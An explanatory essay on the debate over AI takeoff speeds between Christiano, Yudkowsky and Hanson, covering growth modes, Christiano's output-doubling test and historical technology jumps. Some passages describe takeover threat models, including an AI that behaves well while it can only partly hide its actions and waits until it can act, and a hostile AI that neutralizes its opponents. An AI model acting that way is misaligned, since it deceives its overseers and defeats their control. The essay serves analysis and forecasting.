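# Takeoff speeds: how Christiano and Yudkowsky reason about gradual and sudden AI

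## What the dispute is about and how it began

In discussions of artificial intelligence, *takeoff* is the period when AI goes from modest to overwhelming influence on the world. Researchers have argued since at least 2008 about how long it will last and how much of it anyone will notice at the time. The current debate centers on the views of Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano is an American researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their builders intend. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, and is the best-known advocate of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. Both expect superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to arrive and transform the world, but they disagree about the years just before it does.

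Christiano thinks that less powerful AI will have changed the world greatly before very powerful AI arrives. He expects that by then weaker systems will be doing a great deal of useful work, growth will have sped up in stages, and governments will have had to respond. Yudkowsky expects life to stay close to normal until AI kills everyone. In his running comments on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, published in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he gives his main expectation: "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He accepts that the fatal system will have forerunners that someone could identify in hindsight. But he doubts that they will have changed much, partly because regulation keeps new technology out of the economy for years after it works.

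Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if no such four-year doubling comes first. Even in a slow takeoff, a world economy that doubles in four years is growing several times faster than the present one, and it might become unrecognisable only a few years later. Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

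Some writers think the word "slow" is nearly backwards. If weak systems matter, they earn money, which draws investment and speeds up research, so a "slow" takeoff might reach superintelligence sooner than a "fast" one. Christiano made a similar point under the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Yudkowsky called that phrasing disingenuous. He replied that people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect the large effects of AI to come later, counting from today, than he does. They put those effects "earlier" only relative to when superintelligence comes within reach, and the two sides do not agree on that date. Both complaints are fair, because the label describes how steeply a curve rises but readers keep taking it as a claim about dates.

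### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky's first opponent was Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who shared the blog Overcoming Bias with him. They traded posts in June 2008 and then at length from that November. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange, along with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller and the transcript of a 2011 in-person debate. "Foom" is an informal word for a very rapid rise in one AI system's ability through self-improvement. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's description of foom as a local rise that takes weeks or hours rather than years and leaves the system far smarter than anything else around.

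Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably come within a century and that its impact would be almost without precedent. Programmers might write it by hand, or engineers might scan a human brain and run a copy in software (an *emulation*), which Hanson thought more likely. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written system would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

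Hanson's case began with economic history. *Economics Of The Singularity* (Hanson, 2008), an article for an engineering magazine, divided the human past into eras of roughly steady exponential growth, which he called growth modes, separated by abrupt changes in the growth rate.

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous era | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | – | 9 |
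| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times | 10 so far |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | a week to a month | 60 to 250 times | – |

The figure for hunters comes from population, which grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million over 2 million years; for the last few thousand years Hanson used estimates of world output. His "week to a month" in the bottom row is a little too short, because dividing 15 years by his ratios of 60 and 250 gives three months and about three weeks. The correction doesn't change his rough conclusion. Hanson estimated that if the next change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, output would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear departure from trend.

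So Hanson was not predicting slow change in any ordinary sense, and it is far from obvious that such a change would pass Christiano's later test for a slow takeoff. But he rejected the idea that one project could have the explosion to itself. He asked readers to imagine a firm, UberTool, that builds tools for improving its own tools, keeps the results secret, and emerges only when it can dominate most industries. He allowed that the prize would be so large that even a tiny chance of success might tempt an investor, but he asked what it would take to convince anyone that the firm had even that chance. Douglas Engelbart's work was a similar case. He saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. His team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding. Engelbart had the key insights, but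 Hanson argued that tools also need thousands of small improvements, which come from a large community of builders and users. Information also leaks between rivals, which is why the first farmers and the first industrialists never pulled as far ahead of everyone else as the first living things did.

Hanson's position rested on a view about method. He trusted abstractions from the study of economic growth because thousands of researchers had tried them on many cases over decades. He said Yudkowsky relied on his own concepts, which few others had adopted or tested.

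Yudkowsky answered that the tested abstractions all assumed that whatever does the designing stays the same, and that AI would change this. He described history in terms of *optimization*, which means hitting small targets in a huge space of possible designs. Natural selection does this blindly, and humans do it much faster. But with rare exceptions, such as the invention of sex, the process doing the designing had never itself been redesigned. People invented farming, science and computers with the same kind of brain. He argued that an AI able to rewrite its own design would remove that limit, because each improvement would add to its ability to make the next. He expected its progress to be either flat, if the system was too weak to improve itself much, or explosive, which he called "foom". He did not consider Engelbart's mouse a precedent, because it had not improved Engelbart's brain.

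He also objected to grouping brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI under the one word "singularity", which he thought came very close to assuming the conclusion. If the next great innovation were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe that the economy would double every seven years or so. But Hanson's method predicted one-month doublings both from such drugs and from a superintelligence that redesigns itself, so he argued that it had to be too fast for the drugs and too slow for the superintelligence. Hanson replied that his forecast was an average, made without knowing which innovation would come next. He also allowed a chance of between a quarter and a half that the old pattern would not continue.

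In the sharpest exchange, Hanson tried to test Yudkowsky's theory against history. If changes to the process of design matter most, the biggest jumps in growth should line up with them, but they did not line up well. Human culture hardly stands out beside the main events in the fossil record, the jumps to farming and to industry look similar in size to the one that came with the first humans, and writing seems to have followed from farming rather than caused it. Yudkowsky said that Hanson was reading too much into his account, and admitted that he had not thought of farming as a major innovation. Hanson then asked why such a change should be expected to cause the next speed-up if such changes had not caused the past ones. Hanson had the stronger argument on method, because a theory of why history accelerates should fit the dates at which it accelerated. But he could not test Yudkowsky's central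 claim against the historical record, because no inventor in it had been able to redesign the mind that did the inventing.

### Who had been right

Neither man foresaw the route that AI took. Engineers build today's systems by training fairly simple networks on enormous amounts of data, not by emulating brains or writing minds by hand. Yudkowsky came to think that events had gone further in his direction than he had. In October 2017, according to the index *AI Takeoff*, he reopened the argument with a post on AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. In his comments on Christiano's essay, which Alexander quotes, he allows for the possibility that reality will be "again more extreme along the Eliezer-Hanson axis than Eliezer". With "again", he concedes that progress had already gone further than he forecast, though his was supposed to be the extreme view. Bensinger, tanagrabeast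 and colleagues (2025) still use Go as an example in *The Problem*, a MIRI statement that Yudkowsky co-wrote. They point out that Go programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest, and they expect human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence.

Hanson conceded much less. In *Foom Update*, he granted that the new systems performed impressively over a wide range of tasks, but saw nothing in them that made foom more likely (Hanson, 2022). He wrote that they did "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", and that the best was not far ahead of the second and third best. The narrow lead is good evidence for his old point that rivals keep pace. His remark about self-improvement described the systems of early 2022 and has less force now. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the AI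 pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, were warning that automating AI research could set off an intelligence explosion.

*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later restatement in which Hanson still expects a new growth mode at some point in the next few centuries. The transition would take about a decade, after which the economy would double every few months or faster. This position has become unusual among people who work on AI safety. Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that many of them now think AI will probably automate most AI research within a few years.

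### From Hanson to Christiano

Christiano published *Takeoff Speeds* in February 2018, and Alexander describes him as taking over the gradualist side from Hanson. Hanson's argument had relied on the view that minds, and technology generally, are made of very many parts that many different people improve a little at a time. It would be in doubt if intelligence turned out to rest on one simple recipe. Christiano's argument doesn't depend on how simple intelligence is. He needs only the claim that before anyone builds a given AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already matters a great deal. He does doubt that AI still needs some secret ingredient, but his own forecast doesn't rely on progress across many small parts. By 2021 he was arguing, in MIRI's summary, that systems like the language model GPT-3 already were the essential technology, and that developers had only to scale them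 up over the coming decades.

The change made the gradualist position harder to dismiss. It no longer depended on brain emulation or on innovation staying spread over many firms. Christiano also accepted that AI would improve AI and that runaway growth would follow. The remaining disagreement was about continuity, since he expected weaker systems to do the same thing first, more slowly.

He and Yudkowsky debated it directly in the autumn of 2021, in a series of chatroom conversations that MIRI arranged and published almost unedited. Yudkowsky first discussed how hard alignment is with Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, from 5 to 14 September. On 14 and 15 September he commented on *Takeoff Speeds* and had his first live debate with Christiano. After a session with Nate Soares of MIRI and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra joined Yudkowsky and Christiano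 on 20 September. Shulman, the guest from 2008, argued with Yudkowsky about trend lines on 21 and 22 September, and a wider discussion of technological forecasting ran into October. Christiano and Yudkowsky finished their exchange between 19 October and 27 November. Midway through that period, Yudkowsky also debated alignment failures with Rohin Shah of DeepMind.

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent much of the time looking for a prediction they disagreed on that could be checked soon. As Alexander describes it, both expect steady growth, but Yudkowsky expects it to continue only until everyone suddenly dies, so the two worlds would look alike until that day. They eventually bet on when an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

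### What follows for preparation

Alexander argues that if takeoff is slow, people will notice a huge change under way before it becomes lethal. Researchers can test systems somewhat below human level, learn how they misbehave and fix the methods that fail. Many companies and states will be involved, so there will be many opportunities for influence and no one will be in control. If takeoff is fast, respected people may still think transformative AI is thirty years away when it arrives. Safety methods must then work the first time, on a system unlike any their designers could practise on, and whoever owns that system will decide for everyone.

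Takeoff speed affects who should work on alignment and when. In *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect...*, Shlegeris (2022) expects that in a slow takeoff, alignment problems will appear in weaker commercial systems, and industry will work on many of them for its own reasons. In a fast takeoff, more of the research falls to the few people who worry about extinction in advance. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* presents the case that it could make sense to start takeoff sooner so that it is more gradual, if time during takeoff is worth more than time before it because researchers then have the relevant systems in front of them. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson expects concrete signs of trouble before it is too late, and sees little reason to spend heavily now on problems that nobody can yet study in an actual design.

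This assumes that people will act on warnings and that lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. Yudkowsky disputes both. He pointed to Covid, when regulators kept moving slowly even though the waves were fairly predictable. He also argues that an AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has a strong reason to behave well and wait, whereas one that is certain it can hide everything can act, so operators can learn little about the second from the good behavior of the first. If he is right about that, even a gradual rise in ability would leave operators with little evidence about the systems they most need to understand.

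The choice has since become practical. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether self-improving AI is near and whether to slow development down to prevent it, though he doubts that this is the right question. One commentator whom Alexander quotes finds a slow takeoff more frightening than a fast one, because a plan made at the start may be useless by the time anyone can carry it out, and because fairly stupid systems running out of control could kill everyone before a superintelligence exists.

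## Measuring takeoff by how fast the economy doubles

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff uses only gross world product, the total output of the world economy in a year. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. By the same reasoning, he expects an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. The four-year period must end before the one-year period begins. Otherwise almost any takeoff would count as slow, because the four years that end with a one-year doubling already include that doubling.

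Output growing at a steady annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, or about 23 years at 3%. Doubling in four years requires about 19% annual growth, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The test therefore depends on how long the world spends at growth rates between today's and 100%. The table shows two imaginary economies that both start at 100.

| Year | Gradual path: growth | Output | Abrupt path: growth | Output |
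|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 106 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 12% | 119 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 25% | 148 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 50% | 223 | 10% | 120 |
| 5 | 100% | 445 | 100% | 240 |

The gradual path counts as a slow takeoff because output grows 2.2-fold in the four years before the year in which it doubles. On the abrupt path, output grows by only 20% in the corresponding four years, so the takeoff is fast.

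Some fairly gradual paths also count as fast. If the growth rate triples each year, from about 1% to 4%, 11%, 33% and then 100%, output rises by only about 55% in the four years before the doubling year. People would know during the year of 33% growth that something extraordinary was happening, but the takeoff would still fail Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

In his discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky was willing to argue the fast side if an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as the first one-year doubling. He asked for this because in his main scenario nobody is alive to record a year of 100% growth. On that reading, he thought it overwhelmingly likely that no four-year doubling would come first.

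### Human output plus AI output

Christiano gives a simple model of the transition in a comment on the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, which argues that AI might barely affect the economy until it is about to transform it. He supposes that AI is a perfect substitute for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 100 and AI output, *A*, multiplies by *r* each year, total output will double over the next year once 100 + *rA* = 2(100 + *A*), or *A* = 100/(*r* − 2). This happens when AI output equals human output if AI output triples every year, or when it is an eighth of human output if it grows tenfold every year.

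| Time relative to the start of the doubling year | AI output, tripling | Total | AI output, growing tenfold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years before | 1.2 | 101.2 | 0.001 | 100.0 |
| 3 years before | 3.7 | 103.7 | 0.01 | 100.0 |
| 2 years before | 11.1 | 111.1 | 0.1 | 100.1 |
| 1 year before | 33.3 | 133.3 | 1.3 | 101.3 |
| Start | 100 | 200 | 12.5 | 112.5 |
| 1 year after | 300 | 400 | 125 | 225 |

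If AI output triples each year, total output rises 1.98-fold in the four years before the doubling year. Ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling, so tripling is close to the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff. If AI output grows tenfold each year, total output rises by 12.5% over those four years, or by about 26% if human output also grows at 3% a year, so the takeoff is clearly fast. Even with tripling, there is little early warning, because two years before the doubling year begins, AI has added only 11% to what humans produce.

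When he wrote the comment, Christiano thought that the output of general AI systems was more than tripling each year, which alone would suggest a fast takeoff. But he thought the model left out several things that would slow takeoff. The most important is that humans and AI are partly complements, meaning that they produce more together than the sum of what each would produce alone. One source of this is that AI systems may be able to do short tasks well before they can do long ones, and he gave perhaps a 30% chance that this would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow. Building computers and running large training runs also takes time, so doubling the supply of AI labor would not double research output. And investment cannot keep multiplying once it reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

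He also listed reasons to expect a faster takeoff. Companies might put much of their AI labor into improving AI, which would speed up progress while AI's total output is still small. The economic return on running more AI systems, which he thought was then very low, might also rise as the systems improve. One reader replied that complementarity was low enough to ignore, but agreed that slow takeoff would be likely if this was wrong.

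Christiano had earlier put the chance of a fast takeoff at 30%. In the comment he raised it to between 40 and 50%, but nearly all of that was for worlds close to the boundary. He put the chance of a sudden leap of the kind Yudkowsky's side has in mind below 10%. So if the world narrowly fails the four-year test, that will be only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, since Christiano also thinks a narrow failure quite likely.

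Whether a takeoff counts as slow or fast under this test also depends on when it happens. Suppose the first one-year doubling begins in January 2030. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would have to double over the four years before that. With growth of about 3% in 2026, it would have to grow by about 25% a year from 2027 to 2029. Someone who expects superintelligence to transform the economy by 2030 will therefore usually predict a fast takeoff, even if they expect AI systems to improve quite smoothly until then.

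### Whether output is the right thing to watch

Yudkowsky's main objection is that regulators and slow-moving institutions limit growth more than a shortage of ideas does. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, he argues, but getting permission to sell it takes years, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. Rich countries could raise output enormously by opening their borders and building more houses, but they forbid both, and he expects them to forbid AIs from building houses too. Perfect machine translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, because few of them are about language.

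In Yudkowsky's view, inventions succeed in the economy only if they are clever enough to get around the rules. For example, the authorities had outlawed e-gold, an early form of digital money. A version that was 10% better would have achieved nothing, but Bitcoin was able to escape them. By analogy, AI would stay out of most of the economy until it was strong enough to overpower governments, and then it would no longer need their approval. A company might have the technology for a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators would have approved it.

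Christiano replied that AI could help people make factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data center. Some governments might refuse to let anyone build these, but he thought it improbable that all would. He also did not think AI had to reach every household. Google was already about 1% of the American economy, and he imagined that it and its peers might grow to between 10 and 20%. Companies adopt today's AI slowly and would adopt very powerful AI quickly, so he expected them to adopt the systems in between at an intermediate speed.

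Yudkowsky thought that a system in the middle stage would have to meet an unlikely set of conditions. It would have to be general enough to double the world economy, and businesses would have to adopt it almost at once. Then four years would have to pass without anyone building something more general and more dangerous. He had a good point, because Christiano's argument that slightly worse systems come first does not show that they come four years earlier. But his claim about regulation covers the whole world, and one large country with looser rules would be enough to weaken it.

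The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to the measure itself. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that what matters is the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Advances in AI would lead to both economic growth and the point of no return, but the two may depend on different AI abilities and follow them after different delays. Companies might need years to spread a new technology through the economy, whereas a hostile AI would only need to neutralize its opponents. Growth could therefore speed up after the point of no return had passed.

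Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. World growth did not clearly pick up until about 1850. Christiano has compared a slow takeoff to a much faster Industrial Revolution, and Kokotajlo answers that the contest for control of much of the world was largely over before that revolution showed up in growth figures. He admits that the analogy is imperfect and that faster growth may come before such a contest is decided. He claims only that the two are loosely connected.

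He would rather judge a takeoff by the conditions before the point of no return: whether smaller accidents serve as warnings, whether the people in charge understand the risk, whether many groups hold power and use different kinds of AI, and how strange the world has already become. These conditions are closer to what anyone preparing for AI needs to know, but bets are easier to settle with output figures. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano still expected growth to come first, because companies can develop and release AI products much faster than earlier technologies. That argument is stronger for software than for factories or medicine.

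Output statistics can also hide very large changes. If half the cost of a standard basket of goods goes on things that AI makes ten times cheaper, and the other half stays the same, the price of the basket falls from 100 to 55. If AI makes the first half ten thousand times cheaper, the price falls to about 50. The second AI is far more powerful, but its effect measured in baskets is only slightly larger.

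Kokotajlo was also the corresponding author of AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), which applied Christiano's test to all of economic history. AI Impacts, a group that studies the prospects of AI, looked for periods when world output doubled in *n* years without having doubled before in 4*n* years or less. It found two. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC, without having doubled before in 4,000 years or less. It also doubled in the 6,000 years from 10,000 to 4000 BC, probably without having doubled before in 24,000 years or less. The second period includes the beginning of farming, one of the changes in Hanson's series of growth modes.

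The three centuries after 1300 are nearly a third case, but output had already doubled within the 1,200 years before 1200. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify either, so by this standard the world has had no fast takeoff for 5,000 years.

Christiano had believed that no past acceleration would fail his test. He accepted the correction but suspected that better data would make these jumps look less sharp. His doubt is reasonable, since AI Impacts took its figures from Wikipedia, which relies mostly on one economist's estimates, and the figures are sparse for the earliest period. Even if both cases are real, they support Yudkowsky only modestly. They show that growth can jump to a new rate with little warning in the earlier figures, but the jumps took thousands of years.

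### The forecasts of 2021

In their 2021 debate, Christiano and Yudkowsky considered betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in some year before the end. Christiano thought this was very likely. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to achieve unless someone used AI to persuade voters to allow more housing. He wanted to exclude a rebound from the pandemic, but agreed that a year of 10% growth clearly caused by AI would look like the start of Christiano's scenario.

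World growth has stayed close to 3% a year since the rebound, so the forecast of 10% has not come true. The forecast has no deadline and can fail only if catastrophe comes first, so nobody can judge it yet. Even 10% growth would fall well short of the 19% a year needed for the economy to double in four years.

Christiano guessed in 2021 that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and about $100 billion on hardware research. He expected this spending to reach trillions before AI took over, mostly in the hope of future profit, with revenues probably in the trillions as well. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model, though he could imagine hundreds of billions.

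Part of today's AI spending goes to Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that its data center revenue was $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, a rate of about $430 billion a year. That figure leaves out buildings, electricity, salaries and other firms' chips, so total spending is higher. But much of the equipment serves paying customers and is not research spending in Christiano's sense. Christiano's figure of trillions of dollars is not yet established, but it looks much less extravagant than it did in 2021.

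Heavy investment in AI has had no visible effect on world economic growth, which partly matches what Christiano and Yudkowsky each expected. Yudkowsky had also allowed for this outcome, writing the day after the debate that even a trillion dollars of AI research might not matter because the fatal system could be an odd prototype outside the main line of research.

Christiano's most specific forecast concerned Codex, OpenAI's early system for writing code. He suggested that its revenue might quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Even if it started at $10 million in 2021, revenue would reach $160 million in 2025 and $320 million in 2026. In December 2025, Anthropic announced that its coding tool, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its public release. Christiano offered his numbers loosely and for one product, but they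 were far too low as a guide to coding assistants in general.

The error matters for his larger argument. To go from $10 million to $1 billion in four years, revenue must more than triple each year. In his own model, AI output growing that fast is near the line between slow and fast takeoff. Yudkowsky had said that if he bet on any product's income jumping, he would choose one in a lightly regulated field, such as Codex. But he made no firm forecast, and said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years.

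Christiano also predicted that Nvidia would lose its markup. He said its graphics chips sold for ten times their cost, and that Nvidia had kept the lead that let it charge this much because so little money was at stake. He expected rivals such as Google to catch up and the cost of computing to fall over the following years. He had already lost a similar bet on share prices the previous year, when his semiconductor stocks rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%.

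Nvidia reported on 17 November 2026 that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was 74.8%, up from 73.4% a year earlier. Across the whole company, prices were therefore about four times direct cost. Christiano's tenfold figure was for the chips alone, so the two are not directly comparable, but the margin shows no sign of the erosion he predicted. The company expects a margin of 71 to 72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), which would still leave prices at about three and a half times direct cost.

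Five years on, this forecast has failed. Nvidia made an operating profit of $77.5 billion in the quarter, so small profits can no longer explain why it keeps its lead. Yudkowsky earns no credit for the result, since he declined to make a counterprediction, but he was right when he said during the debate that such a lasting lead didn't seem to fit Christiano's view of the world. Christiano expects competition to stop any AI project from getting far ahead, yet one company has kept very large profits in the AI chip market for years, even though rivals had a strong incentive to compete for them.

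## Trend lines and past jumps in technology

Christiano's main reason for expecting a slow takeoff is a general argument about technology:

1. A slightly worse version of something is easier to build, so somebody builds it first.
2. The slightly worse version has almost as much impact.
3. So impact grows smoothly, and very large effects come after merely large ones.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander supports this with a graph of British output, a smooth exponential curve on which the Industrial Revolution is hard to find.

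Christiano's argument also depends on heavy investment. Where many well-funded teams compete to improve something, he thinks they will already have taken the easy large gains, so later advances will be small. He expects AI to be such a field long before it is dangerous. He told Yudkowsky that he would move toward the opposing view if AI spending jumped from $100 billion over the field's whole history to $1 trillion in a single year.

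### Why 95% of the technology may not be enough

Yudkowsky agrees that forerunners exist but doubts that they matter much. In his comments in Yudkowsky and Christiano, he argues that a system with 95% of its successor's technology need not have even 10% of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical and of little use to anyone. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none of them flew like a Flyer with a fifth of the speed. No currency launched a year before Bitcoin had all but one of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, added little to known methods and still broke the trend in Go. He gives these cases, along with the gap between chimpanzees and humans, as counterexamples to the inference that similar technology has similar impact, but he doesn't claim that AI must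 follow any one of them.

Christiano replied that he had no strong view about shares of technology. He claims that if one system can foom in a day, then years earlier there was a system that could foom in a month, and that one would have done it first. This version is harder to attack with lists of ingredients. He can also use it to answer the Wright Flyer example, since engineers had to improve the plane greatly before it affected how people travelled, and by then aviation was becoming an industry.

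Nuclear weapons are a harder case for Christiano, who accepted that they were further toward Yudkowsky's end of the spectrum than almost anything else. But the bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop, and the country that built it accounted for about 35% of world spending on munitions. The nuclear analogy also mixes two events. Katja Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that Yudkowsky's comparison concerns a single nuclear pile going quickly from nearly inert to extremely reactive. The other event is the leap in the power of explosives between 1940 and 1945, and only that leap can appear on a graph of technological progress.

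Yudkowsky also attacked the condition about money, saying that decisive work often happens where few people are investing. The Wright brothers' budget was a tiny part of all spending on transportation. Companies were putting billions into better software when AlphaGo appeared, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's hardware was building anything like it. He thought Christiano's forecast required a world without "secrets" in the investor Peter Thiel's sense, meaning discoverable truths that few people know. In the real world, someone might spend $1 billion on the approach that works before anyone else had spent $100 million on it.

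Yudkowsky allowed that powerful AI might come from the field attracting the most investment, and that histories of technology may overemphasize outsiders because they make better stories. Five years later, the leading systems are still large language models, the best-funded line of AI research. This favors Christiano's view so far, though a later prototype could still come from somewhere else.

### Counting past jumps

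The best evidence on how often technology jumps comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which researchers kept expanding until 2020. It covers 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the strength of chess programs. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the team collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced suddenly, using friends, readers, a bounty and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. They kept cases they could find data for and left out measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

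They measured jumps in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity has been rising by two units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, a new machine takes it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the machine arrived 95 years early. They called a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred large. A researcher also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out.

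*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 substantial jumps, 39 of them large. It lists ten events that caused a jump both large and robust: the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile and a ceramic superconductor. About a third of the trends studied contained at least one such jump.

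This gives two possible base rates. Each trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any year, or 2% over twenty years. But about 14% of the progress in an average trend came in those jumps. The 14% is the better starting point for takeoff, where the question is whether a particular stretch of progress will come all at once. It is too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts treats its figures as a loose upper bound. Even so, Grace came to think that large jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

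Jumps were also more common in trends that tracked a feature of some product, such as the size of ships. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 substantial jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. This fits the idea that progress is smoother on whatever people care about most, though Grace leaves the effect of effort open. In 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump, so a jump may be a sign of more fast progress to come.

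Some of the mechanisms support Yudkowsky's view. The Wright Flyer could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. Aircraft then improved steadily in speed and range, but their speed didn't matter for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. Two pilots did this in 1919, going about four times as fast as the best liner. Gradual progress in aircraft had produced a sudden jump in the speed of ocean travel. The intercontinental missile produced a similar jump, since a missile must go extremely fast to cross the Atlantic at all. Grace adds that someone watching the trend in rocket speeds could have predicted that jump.

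The study included two trends in AI. It found no jump of ten years or more in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018. It found none in image recognition either when AlexNet, the program that set off the boom in neural networks, arrived in 2012, although the earlier trend was only two years long. A ten-year threshold is also very coarse for AI. Four years separated the early Codex from coding tools that earned a billion dollars a year, and a system that arrived four years early would not have counted as a jump.

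### Choosing the measure and the comparison

The same technology can look sudden or gradual depending on what the graph shows. These cases come from AI Impacts and Grace.

| Technology | A measure with a large jump | Another way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive: about 7,000 years | Explosive power per dollar: no clear progress |
| Aircraft | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic: 351 years | Airspeed records, 1903–1976: one jump, of 19 years |
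| First transatlantic telegraph | Time to send a short message: 2,085 years | Messages over about 1,400 words: a ship was faster |
| Great Eastern | Ship size against an exponential trend: about 400 years | Ship size against an accelerating trend: 11 to 13 years |

AlphaGo shows the same problem within AI. It beat the European champion in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a record of talks in September 2021, Christiano tried to work out how far ahead of its time AlphaGo was. Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980, where a stone is the handicap between neighboring amateur ranks. The 2015 version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the programs of 2012, so it was close to trend. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, gained about eight more. Christiano granted that this put DeepMind about five years ahead of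 the nearest competition.

He then redid the calculation in Elo points, the scale used to rate chess and Go players. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That is 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. Faster hardware accounted for at least two of those 11 years, and ratings from games that a program plays against itself tend to exaggerate differences. These corrections reduced the lead to seven to nine years. His final guess was ten, the minimum for AI Impacts to count a jump as substantial.

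Yudkowsky suspected that someone had chosen stones as the unit of Go strength in hindsight, because they made the curve look smooth. Christiano replied that he was using a stone only as a fixed number of Elo points, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. This answers the objection about hindsight, but Christiano's estimate of the jump had still doubled during one conversation.

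Christiano attributed AlphaGo's jump to increased spending. One programmer had done most of the work on Zen, a leading earlier Go program, and then a large laboratory took up the problem. He expected AlphaGo to look unremarkable if progress were plotted against spending rather than time. This is plausible, but he said he did not know the history in much detail and was offering something closer to a prediction. If he is right, AlphaGo is a poor guide to a field where companies already spend hundreds of billions.

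The choice of *reference class*, the set of past cases that supplies the base rate, can by itself determine the answer. Christiano compared AI with computers, semiconductors, airplanes, rockets, cars, solar panels and genome sequencing, and thought Yudkowsky was comparing it with nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky said he could just as easily point to the Wright Flyer. Both men therefore treated aviation as a precedent, but Christiano was referring to its decades of steady improvement and Yudkowsky to the first flight.

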